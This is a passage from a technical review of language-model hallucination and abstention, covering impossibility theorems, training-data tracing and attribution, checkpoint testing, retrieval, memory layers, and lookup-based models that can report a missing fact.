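Karpowicz uses an economics theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont to prove that no process can have all four properties when the components compete over a fact they all hold. When they don't, the impossibility may not hold.

A second version of the result applies when components report probabilities. Suppose two components give the actual next token probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the model averages them to get 50%. If the loss is −ln(probability), the components' average loss is 1.20, while the combined forecast's loss is only 0.69. Karpowicz interprets the difference as confidence that the components did not supply. The difference is zero if both components give that token the same probability.

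This difference can arise whether the sentence is true or false, and Karpowicz says that excess confidence does not by itself make an answer wrong. In a third version, which applies to the transformer networks behind current models, the size of the difference depends on how the analyst divides the network into components, although the division does not affect the output.

Karpowicz's example of a question about diplomatic talks shows how little the theorem restricts abstention. A model knows that two countries were negotiating and that one wanted a trade agreement, but it doesn't know the outcome. Saying only that it has no information about the outcome would leave out relevant knowledge, and inventing a 15% cut in tariffs would be a hallucination. It could also say what the talks were about and that it doesn't know how they ended. Karpowicz objects that users may find this last reply unsatisfying,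 which is a real drawback, but the reply contains no falsehood. The theorem limits how good an answer can be in four respects at once, and an answer can stay within that limit without saying anything untrue.

### How rare the inevitable errors can be

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version of Xu and colleagues' result, in which one fixed set of correct answers makes every possible model wrong on infinitely many inputs. They argue that this has no practical importance, because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but if users ask question n with probability 1/2ⁿ, they will see an error only about once in a million questions.

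Their main theorem is that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, whatever the truth is and whatever people tend to ask. They assume that the training questions come independently from the same distribution as the users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable.

The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for any other question. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data the program will have memorised almost every question users ask.

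This could require an impractical amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ different strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better in the worst case without making assumptions about how language works. They don't propose building the program, but use it to argue that when a real model hallucinates, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithm, and that diagonal proofs can't explain the failure.

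Suzuki and colleagues count a blank as a hallucination unless a blank is an acceptable answer. If a blank instead counts as an abstention, the memorising program never hallucinates, even with very little data, and more data only increases its coverage. The program is in effect a database of questions and answers, so it can't answer a familiar question phrased in new words. Bastounis and colleagues call the ability to do this consistent reasoning.

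Suzuki and colleagues defend ignoring very rare errors by pointing to data compression, where engineers accept a method that fails on sequences that almost never occur. This is reasonable when questions arise by chance, but less reassuring when someone chooses them deliberately, because anyone who has an AI's code could write one of the failure questions that Bastounis and colleagues describe. That could matter for a system that strangers have reason to attack, but it hardly matters for ordinary questions, such as when someone's birthday is.

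### Why these theorems do not settle factual questions

Imamura's theorem depends only on a system's inputs and outputs, so it applies equally to a neural network, a database, a theorem prover or any combination of them. It also applies to people, if a computer could in principle simulate their reasoning. Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that uses outside knowledge, because such a model learns about the truth from more than its training examples. Imamura's theorem still applies to that model. It therefore gives no reason to think that text predictors are worse than databases. A database with correct entries gives no false answers, but it returns "no record found" for almost every possible question, so it has the same trade-off between soundness and coverage.

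The computability theorems also give no error rate for ordinary factual questions, as Imamura states. The inseparable sets they rely on have to be infinite. A table of the birthdays of everyone alive would have about eight billion rows, and computability theory does not rule out a program that uses it to answer every question about those birthdays correctly. The real obstacles are missing data and unreliable memory, which the statistical bound on pretrained models and the theorem about limited memory address.

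Full coverage is also a much higher standard than useful coverage. A theorem prover with a generous time limit could be sound and settle most of the questions its users ask, even though it would miss infinitely many that nobody will ever ask. OpenAI's position that hallucination is avoidable is consistent with all of these results. Anyone who argues that abstention can't eliminate false answers about people, places and books has to base that argument on the weakness of the model's confidence signals.

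## Recording during training what a model has learned

A developer can get evidence about a model's knowledge that the model's confidence signals don't capture, both from the training text and from testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For example, if no training document gives a person's birthday, any date the model states is a guess, however confident it is.

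A knowledge map would put this evidence to use. It would have to do three things:

- Record which facts appeared in the training data, how often, when and in which sources.
- Record whether the model can currently state each fact.
- Answer queries about both while the model is writing a reply.

"Knowledge map" is a description of these requirements, and no established method goes by that name. Researchers have built several of the parts separately.

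Suppose one training document gives the birthday of Edith Marlow, an invented botanist, as 12 March 1891. Her entry in the map would contain the date, a count of one, a link to the document and the latest test result, such as 17 correct answers in 20 attempts. When someone asked for her birthday, a program would read the entry and either release the model's answer or replace it with "I don't know".

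### Searching the training text

*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that uses a suffix array to count how often any phrase occurs in trillions of tokens. A suffix is all the text from one position to the end, and the array lists every suffix in sorted order. Each occurrence of "Edith Marlow was born" starts a suffix, and sorting places these suffixes next to each other, so the size of that block is the count. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding either end of the block takes about 42 comparisons for 4.6 trillion tokens.

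*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to compare replies from the open OLMo models with their entire training data. It finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the data and keeps the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by the words they share with the conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply. In one example, it matched a sentence about the Space Needle and the 1962 World's Fair to a web page with the same words. The researchers warn that a match does not show that the document caused the reply and should not count as supporting evidence.

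Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. It measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result, which is 1 if the true source always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but scored 0.30 to 0.45 lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared.

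In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by indexing people, places and organisations instead of strings. They labelled 400 million mentions in the English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, a program that identifies names from context and another that works out what words such as "he" or "the team" refer to. The index therefore separates mentions of Buffalo the city from mentions of "Buffalo" the football team. At least 97% of the passages it returned were about the right entity, compared with as few as 27% for a search that included every known alias and ignored capital letters.

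LMEnt also includes 12 small models trained on this text, with about 4,000 saved checkpoints and a record of which passages each model was trained on at each step. It is the closest thing yet to a knowledge map, because it links what a model was trained on, and when, to what it could answer afterwards. But its largest model has only 1 billion parameters, and its records stop at the end of pretraining.

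### Estimating which documents shaped an answer

A text index can show that a document contains a fact, but not that the document affected the model. The direct test would be to remove the document, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every document is impractical, so researchers estimate the result, usually with influence functions:

influence of document d on answer q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

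L is the training loss. The gradient ∇L(d) lists how the loss on document d would change if each weight increased slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, and its inverse keeps a few sensitive directions from dominating the result. The result is large and positive if training on the document also makes the answer more probable.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this method, called TrackStar, to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training text. The paper compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, on about 5,400 facts.

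| Method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Rise in the correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11 points |

For the last column, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a passage from the method's top ten, and averaged the effect. Word search was twice as good at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar found had a much larger effect on the answer. So the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most influence what the model says about it.

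Some of the influential passages suggest that the model was guessing. It correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the passage ranked most influential was about a political scientist who shares only his first name. A model that guesses cities from names will sometimes be right, but it will also produce plausible falsehoods about other people with Ethiopian names. Attribution could in principle expose such guesses, but TrackStar's top ten passages included one stating the fact for only about half of the facts, so the lack of such a passage is weak evidence of a guess. Chang and colleagues found that influence matched factual support more closely in larger models and later in training.

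A fact that a model has learned well can also be harder to trace. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that the usual loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. When p is 99%, this factor reduces the gradient to 1% of what it would otherwise be. The few tokens that state the fact then contribute little to the document's gradient compared with the rest of the text.

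They demonstrated the problem by teaching a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so that they knew which documents were responsible. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, it found fewer than 10%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced its success to almost zero. Removing the 1 − p factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. Edith Marlow's birthday is easier to trace because it has only one source, but a real training set contains millions of sentences of the form "X was born on Y", which look just like those irrelevant documents.

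In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter check during pretraining. They trained pairs of small models, one with and one without the sentences that carry a particular fact or grammatical pattern, and tested whether attribution pointed to those sentences. The sentences it ranked highly were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. The researchers also note that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks, and that the effect of removing one document can vary with the randomness of training.

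### Teaching a model to name its sources

Source-aware training is meant to store each fact's source in the model along with the fact. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave identifiers to 100,000 documents containing birth dates, employers and other facts about invented people. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on this text, then used half of the documents to fine-tune it to answer questions and cite a document. They tested it on the other half.

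The best version answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly. When its answer was correct, its first choice of source was right 47.3% of the time. It therefore gave both a correct answer and the correct source for about 42% of the questions.

This version repeated the identifier after every sentence. When the identifier appeared only at the beginning or end of a document, the model seemed to link it to the document as a whole and could not cite it for a single fact without first reciting the rest of the document. The model also needed to see each document with its sentences in several orders. Copying individual facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. A follow-up, *Cite Pretrain* (2025), added generated text to train the model to go from source to fact and from fact to source, which expanded the training text about sevenfold.

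The citation comes from the same weights as the answer, so it can be wrong for the same reasons. But a citation is much easier to check than a confidence score. A program could open the cited document and withhold the answer if the document doesn't support it. In this experiment, that would have left about 42% coverage with almost no false answers. That result depends on every document being true and each fact appearing in only one document, and neither condition holds for real training data.

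### Testing the model as it trains

None of these records directly shows whether the model can currently state a fact. The simplest way to find out is to ask it repeatedly during training.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into OLMo's training data. They measured the probability of the correct completions after every training step. In the main experiments, the model saw each passage ten times, 100 steps apart. The probability jumped after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. It fell fastest at first, and each doubling of the time since the last exposure erased roughly the same share of the original gain.

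The researchers infer a "learnability threshold" from this pattern. If a fact reappears in training before the model has lost the previous gain, the gains accumulate until the model can state the fact. At longer intervals, the model loses each gain before the next and never learns the fact, however long training lasts. A birthday mentioned in a single document would usually appear too rarely to be learned.

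The way a developer tests whether a model has learned a fact also affects the result. Probabilities rose most for sentences identical to the training text, less for paraphrases and least for conclusions that combined several sentences. A test that reuses the source's wording will therefore overstate how well the model can answer users who word their questions differently. Training on paraphrases almost eliminated the difference between identical sentences and paraphrases.

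Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps and found that how often a fact appeared in training did not fully determine whether the model retained it. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times and forgot roughly 5% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. They also counted how often the answer to each question switched between right and wrong across successive checkpoints. The more often it had switched, the more easily a contradictory statement in the prompt could override the final model's answer. Repeated testing during training may therefore show how firmly a model has learned a fact, which a single correct answer can't show.

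### One rare birthday in three records

The table uses four possible cases for Edith Marlow's birthday to show how the text index, attribution and checkpoint tests can each go wrong.

| What happened | Text index | Attribution | Checkpoint tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model saw the date but did not learn it | Finds the date, so the fact looks safe | May point to other people's birthdays | Correctly show a failure |
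| The model learned the date, then later training overwrote it | Finds the date, so the fact looks safe | May still point to the document if it used an old checkpoint | Show a success until someone repeats the test |
| The document says that she turned 40 on 12 March 1931 | Finds no match for the 1891 date | May find the document | Show a success if the model worked out the year |
| The document gives the wrong date | Finds the wrong date | Points to the document | Show a success if the answer key comes from the document |

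A program that required both a match in the index and a recent successful test would catch the first two problems. In the third case, it would withhold a correct answer. In the fourth, it would release a false answer because all the records would agree. To catch that error, the program would need a second independent source, which the training data don't contain for a singleton fact.

### Why the record of abilities goes stale

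A record of what a model has read is easy to keep current, because each new batch of text only adds entries. Keeping track of what the model can state is much harder, because facts share weights and training on facts about one botanist can weaken its recall of another. A test result, like the labels used in abstention training, therefore strictly applies only to the checkpoint that produced it.

A developer could try to predict the damage instead of retesting everything. For a small step, the change in the loss on a fact is approximately the fact's gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. The method is closely related to the calculation behind influence functions and would share some of their weaknesses. It would also require a gradient for every fact in the map. Its errors would build up over many thousands of steps, so the developer would still have to retest regularly.

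The problem is less serious for a model whose weights stay fixed after release, because one full round of tests would remain valid until the next version, although the facts themselves could change. It is most serious for a model that keeps learning while people use it, and an up-to-date map would also be most useful for such a model.

### Statements with no single source

Many correct statements have no entry to look up because the model worked them out. In one TrackStar example, the question was about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, and the most influential passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess but doesn't state it. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which models recalled some facts even though the training data never mentioned the subject and the answer together. That research attributed the successes to common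 answers and related facts.

A map that blocked every statement without a source would also block sums, translations and most useful advice. It could instead apply only to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays and book titles. A program would then have to distinguish these facts from statements a model can work out. Van Sheltema's language shows that the boundary is unclear.

### Whether a coarse map would be enough

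A developer might avoid much of this difficulty by recording how well the training data cover each person or topic instead of tracking every fact. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system, which queries an index of 4 trillion training tokens while the model writes.

The system first counts how often the names in the question appear in the training data. If they appear fewer than 1,000 times on average, it looks up relevant Wikipedia passages before the model answers. After each sentence, a small language model extracts the claims, such as "this director's mother is Anna Żuławski", and the system counts the training passages that contain both names. If there are none, it looks up the subject and has the model rewrite the sentence. In this example, the two names never appeared together, and the search led to the correct answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

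On questions that require combining several facts, the system raised the accuracy of OLMo models by 5 to 12 percentage points over the best competing method, which in most cases relied on the model's internal signals or a fixed schedule of searches. It also worked for models whose training data are secret. When the OLMo index was used in place of GPT-5's training text, GPT-5's accuracy on one set of questions rose to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative. Popular facts probably appear in most large collections of web text, so a coarse index may not have to match the model's training data exactly.

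These gains come from both spotting doubtful claims and looking up better information, and only the first would help a model that abstains. Min and colleagues measured the first separately by examining sentences that contained hallucinations, taken from questions the model had got wrong. The check on pairs of names caught 52% of these sentences on one set of questions and 47% on the other. In most of the sentences it missed, the two names did appear together but had a different relationship from the one the model stated. Also searching for the whole claim as a phrase raised the rates to 81% and 77%.

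The sample contained only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often the checks would flag true statements. The phrase search would flag any true claim worded differently in the training text, and even the check on names can fail if a document uses "NYC" and the model writes "New York City". After a false alarm, QuCo-RAG only runs an unnecessary search, whereas a system that abstained would withhold a correct answer.

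A map that recorded only how familiar each name is would be too coarse, because the model would still have given many false answers about well-known subjects. Without any lookup, the smallest OLMo model answered 11–13% of questions correctly when the names in them appeared 50 times or fewer on average, and 23–30% when the names were more common. Accuracy did not clearly improve beyond that, even for names that appeared more than 5,000 times.

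In LMEnt, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer (the pair count) predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one, or than the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. The largest model answered 66% of questions correctly when the pair appeared together often, compared with 7.4% of questions overall. Pair counts would also help with invented citations, since a made-up thesis title is unlikely to appear near the supposed author's name. They would help less with a question such as which of two well-known colleagues was born first, because both names and both dates may appear together many times. To answer that, a program would have to read the passages, and it could then take the answer from them instead of from the model's weights.

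## Keeping facts in a separate store and looking them up

A system that reads stored text while it answers can take a person's birthday from that text instead of recalling it from the model's weights. The simplest designs add documents to the input of an unchanged model. The most thorough ones train a model from scratch to query a store for facts it would otherwise memorise. Abstention depends mostly on whether the lookup returns an explicit "not found" when the store lacks the fact, and whether the model then declines to answer.

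### Adding documents to the prompt

Retrieval means fetching text from an outside store while a model answers. In the usual design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program ranks the store's passages by how well they match the user's question. It copies the best few into the prompt, and the model writes an answer from the question and the passages. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can still answer from memory.

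By default, this kind of search returns the closest matches even when none of them contains the answer. A program that requests the four best matches for a question about the birthday of Edith Marlow, the invented botanist, will get four passages even if they are all about other botanists, so the model has to detect that the answer is missing.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models do this. It calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer does not have to be true, so a program can apply the definition without knowing the right answer. Musique is a set of questions that each combine two to four facts, and 55.4% of its contexts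 were insufficient.

Retrieval increased the share of correct answers but made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is intended, since a model should answer when the documents contain the answer. Gemini must also have known some answers without documents, so the prompt's wording probably affected its 100% figure. But when the documents were insufficient, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may raise a model's confidence. If so, a passage about the right person may mislead a model much as a familiar name does.

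Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would prevent wrong answers but also withhold many correct ones. Models still answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context correctly, by guessing between a few options, recalling the answer or filling a gap in the documents from memory. If half of all contexts are insufficient and a model gets 40% of those questions right, this rule would withhold correct answers to a fifth of all questions.

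Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and withheld the answers with the lowest combined scores. In the best case, this raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points over using confidence alone at the same coverage. The label did not help the open model Gemma on Musique, where Gemma got few questions right. Fine-tuning another open model, Mistral, to say "I don't know" made it abstain more but answer fewer questions correctly, and it still answered wrongly more often than it abstained.

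These models are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at detecting when the retrieved passages lack the answer. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* recommends checking whether the passages are sufficient before the model writes anything, and fetching or reordering passages to improve the context. A failed check then substitutes for "not found", although it depends on another model's judgement.

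Sufficiency also doesn't protect against a false document. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages for each of 1,000 questions and told them to abstain if the evidence was missing or misleading. When the five included two related passages without the answer, accuracy on the answered questions was 54.9%, close to the 56.9% in the best condition. In the misleading condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and added four passages that contained no answer. The instruction to abstain failed in this condition. The test is demanding because no other passage gives the right answer, so a model would have to know it already or notice something odd in the altered passage.

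### Retrieval in legal research

Some companies sold retrieval to lawyers as a way to avoid invented cases. In 2023 Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported the first preregistered test of such products, in which the researchers registered their plan before collecting results. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

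The rates are for products from early 2024, and both the models and the search software have changed since, but they show that the vendors' claims were false at the time. LexisNexis's promise was also narrower than it may have sounded, because a citation can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence citing it.

### Consulting a store during prediction

Some older designs bring the store into the prediction itself. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, describe two of them. The first, kNN-LM (2020), keeps examples from training text, each with the token that came next. While writing, it finds the stored examples most similar to the current text and mixes their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

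p(token) = λ × p_neighbours(token) + (1 − λ) × p_model(token)

Suppose the model gives "March" a probability of 10%, the neighbours give it 60%, and λ is 0.25. The mixture gives it only 22.5%, because the model's prediction carries three-quarters of the weight even when the store holds the exact sentence.

RETRO (2022) fetches whole chunks of similar text and feeds them into the network's layers, which learn during training to use them. Neither design returns "not found" in its basic form, because some stored text is always the nearest, however distant. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) also criticises nearest-neighbour models for looking things up constantly and indiscriminately. These models consult the store to predict the word "the" as well as to predict a date of birth.

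### Lookup tables that the model learns

Memory layers put the store inside the network. Each entry has a key and a value, both of them lists of numbers that training adjusts like any other weights. The layer compares the current hidden state with the keys, picks the k best matches and outputs a blend of their values:

output = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s_k v_k

The blending weights s₁ to s_k come from the softmax formula, so they always add up to one. When a query matches nothing well, the lookup still returns a full-strength blend of poor matches, just as the output layer always produces a full set of probabilities.

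Comparing a query with millions of keys would be slow. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) solved this by building each key from two halves. 1,024 first halves and 1,024 second halves make about a million keys, but the layer compares the query with only 2,048 half-keys to find the best-matching keys.

*Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's use of this method, and argues that a lookup is a more natural way to store facts such as celebrity birthdays and capital cities than ordinary layers are. The base model, with 1.3 billion parameters, correctly answered 7.8% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Adding a memory of about a million entries raised this to 13.7%, and 64 million entries raised it to 20.8%. If the model answered every question, its share of wrong answers fell from about 92% to 79% because it knew more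 rather than abstained. The paper does not measure abstention, and it mentions "fewer hallucinations" only as a hope for future work.

One variant they tried could help with abstention. It added a fixed extra entry to the selected ones, and this entry could in principle absorb the weight when no other entry matches. They tested whether it improved predictions, found small and inconsistent gains, and left it out. Nobody seems to have trained such an entry to mean "no record".

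Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, finds its entries by the wording of the text. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, describe how it works. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, after removing differences such as capital letters. A fixed formula called a hash turns each short phrase into eight row numbers in a very large table. The module joins the learned vectors from those rows and multiplies the result by a gate:

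α = σ(match between the retrieved vector and the current hidden state)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the retrieved vector fits the context poorly, α falls towards zero and the vector has little effect.

The hash gives every phrase an address, including phrases that never appeared in training. Looking up "Edith Marlow" would return values learned from other phrases. The gate can suppress this noise, but a low gate value doesn't mark the fact as missing for the rest of the network, and later layers still predict a date. The table also stores phrases instead of facts. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opens at the end of names and set expressions such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

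Engram was compared with a model that used ordinary layers instead of the table. Both had 27 billion parameters in total and were trained on the same text.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (includes many obscure subjects) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9% | 55.9% |

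The model improved negligibly on obscure facts and much more on reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the table saves early layers from piecing together familiar phrases, which leaves more of the network for harder work. The model still relies heavily on the table to recall facts. When they switched the table off, the model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. The drop overstates how many facts the table holds, because the network had never trained without it.

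Both designs therefore separate some knowledge from the rest of the network, but Feldman and colleagues point out that nobody can directly inspect or edit this kind of memory. A developer cannot open a row and check whether it contains Marlow's birthday.

### Training a model to query a database

Limited-memory language models, which keep facts as readable text in a database, are the most direct attempt to stop a model from memorising facts. Zhao and colleagues began with about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample, and a smaller model learned from that sample to mark the rest. Each fact became a database entry with an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. The database had 54.6 million entries.

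The training text then contained a lookup before each fact. For example, "Napoleon was born on" was followed by a query for Napoleon's birth date, the returned value, and the date from the original sentence. The training loss excluded the returned value, so the model wasn't trained to predict the date from memory, but it did learn to write the query and copy the result.

When the trained model writes a query, a program converts it into a vector and compares it with the stored entries using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the best match scores at least 0.6, the program inserts that entry's value. Otherwise it inserts the word "unknown".

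This is an explicit "not found" at the point where the model needs the fact, but Zhao and colleagues did not train the model to respond to it. In their test of biographies, the model kept writing after "unknown". In T-REx, a test of completing factual statements, a failed match sent the model back to ordinary prediction, so it guessed from its weights.

FactScore measures the share of a text's individual claims that a trusted source supports. On biographies, a model with 382 million parameters and a fact database scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. That is a large improvement for such a small model, but about two-thirds of its claims still lacked support. With the database switched off, its score fell to 12.8%, so most of the improvement came from the lookups.

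*Co-LMLM* replaces the written query with the model's hidden state. The model emits a single marker, and a search program finds the stored fact whose vector is closest to the hidden state at that point. Feldman and colleagues paired every marked fact with a question it answers. Training pulled the vector for the fact's position towards the vector for its own question and away from those for other questions. Facts no longer have to fit the form of entity, relation and value, so the store can include ordinary web pages.

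The table compares versions with 360 million parameters. "Added documents" means ordinary retrieval of four Wikipedia passages.

| System | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary model, added documents | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM, store switched off | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 33.3% |
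| Co-LMLM, added documents | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |

The store helped most with the obscure subjects in PopQA, where memorising works worst. Added documents did better on TriviaQA and T-REx, perhaps because a passage gives the model more information than one short fact. Neither approach made the small model reliable. Even the best combination got fewer than 28% of the SimpleQA Verified questions right.

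*Co-LMLM* is also a step backwards for abstention. If no stored fact reaches a similarity of 0.7, the model falls back on ordinary prediction and the reader never learns that the lookup failed. The researchers chose this design so that the model could still answer questions about facts missing from the store.

Both groups also tested what happens when a developer deletes facts. They used a benchmark on 200 invented authors, removed the entries for some of them, and found the result statistically indistinguishable from a model that had never trained on those authors. Deleting entries is much cleaner than trying to erase facts from weights. But a model that has never seen an author may still invent a birthplace, so the test measures forgetting, not abstention.

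### Where lookups go wrong

Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of *Co-LMLM*'s answers to PopQA questions about rarely viewed subjects. It got 55 right. Of the 45 errors, 32 came from a lookup that failed to return the answer, 12 from not looking up the needed fact, and one from misusing a correct result.

The wrong records the model retrieved often looked reasonable. When asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman, who wrote another. At least five books share the title, so a better response would have been to ask which one. When asked who directed *The Photo*, the model retrieved a cinematographer and then described a photography magazine.

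A model can look up several facts about a subject without looking up the one it needs. When asked for the screenwriter of the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the year, the genre and the director, but never the screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before every answer fixed 101 errors across the 1,399 questions but introduced 63 new ones.

A model can also add facts that are not in the record. In one biography written by Zhao and colleagues' model, a query for the year the footballer Ko Itakura joined a club returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale. The model wrote that he joined in 2013, a year the record did not contain. A reader who saw that a lookup had taken place might trust the date more as a result.

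Larger models given whole documents make more reading errors. Joren and colleagues found that even with sufficient context, models generally gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Some failed to combine facts from different passages or to do the arithmetic. In other cases, the document disagreed with the benchmark's answer, so the model's answer may not have been wrong.

Attaching sources to an answer does not prevent any of these errors. In ordinary retrieval, the model often writes its own citations and can cite a passage that does not support the sentence. A limited-memory system can cite more reliably, because the program inserts the entry itself and can record the document it came from. That record proves where the inserted value came from, but the sentence around it can still be false, like the one about Itakura.

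### Checking each claim before release

A separate program could check the finished answer before the user sees it. It would split the answer into claims, find the source for each, and use a model to check whether the source supports it. It could then delete the unsupported claims or replace them with "I don't know".

The checker has to interpret language, so it makes mistakes too. The best rater that Joren and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged 93% of 115 difficult examples correctly. The published rates imply that it passed 4 of 53 insufficient contexts and rejected 4 of 62 sufficient ones. An older model, built to judge whether a text supports a given statement, passed 3 of the 53 but rejected 17 of the 62, even though it could see the reference answer.

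Judging whether a source supports a claim is a similar task. Suppose a checker with Gemini's error rates examines 1,000 claims, 900 of them supported. It would release about 842 supported claims and 8 unsupported ones, and wrongly delete about 58 supported ones. The share of released claims without support would fall from 10% to 0.9%. If errors were independent, the chance that a 50-claim answer contained only supported claims would rise from 0.5% to 64%, so about a third of such answers would still contain an unsupported claim.

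The real result could be better, because newer models are probably better raters, or worse, because a checker that resembles the model it checks may misread the same passages. For example, if a document says when Marlow was baptised and the model reports this as her birthday, a similar model might well accept it.

Some true claims also need more than one source. "Bob's mother is Alice" and "all of Alice's children were born in New York" together imply that Bob was born in New York. A checker that reads one passage at a time would reject this claim. One that combines passages freely might also accept the claim based on "Bob's mother was born in New York", which doesn't imply it.

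Even a perfect checker would confirm only that a source supports a claim. It would let through the false answer from the altered passage in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, because the passage supports that answer.

### The nearest design to a database's "no record found"

The designs differ in what the model receives when the store lacks the fact.

| Design | Result of looking for a missing fact |
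|---|---|
| Retrieval | The closest passages, whether or not they are relevant |
| Nearest-neighbour models | Next tokens from the most similar stored text |
| Memory layers | A blend of the best matches |
| Engram | Vectors left by other phrases, which the gate can weaken |
| Zhao and colleagues' limited-memory model | The word "unknown", after which the model keeps writing |
| *Co-LMLM* | Nothing, and the model answers from its weights |

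Zhao and colleagues' model comes closest to this design. A developer could complete it by making the program, instead of the model, respond to "unknown". The program would block any date or name at that point and insert "I have no record of this". None of the studies described here tested such a rule, though it would require no new way of storing facts.

Even with the rule, the lookup would be less exact than a database's, because the program accepts any entry above a similarity threshold instead of requiring an exact key. It therefore has the same trade-off as a confidence score. Lowering the threshold returns more wrong records, and raising it misses more facts that the store holds under another wording. Zhao and colleagues also tried restricting the model to queries that exist in the database, which lowered the larger model's FactScore from 31.9% to 23.5%. This restriction would also make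 absence harder to detect, because the model would have to replace a query about a missing person with one about someone else.

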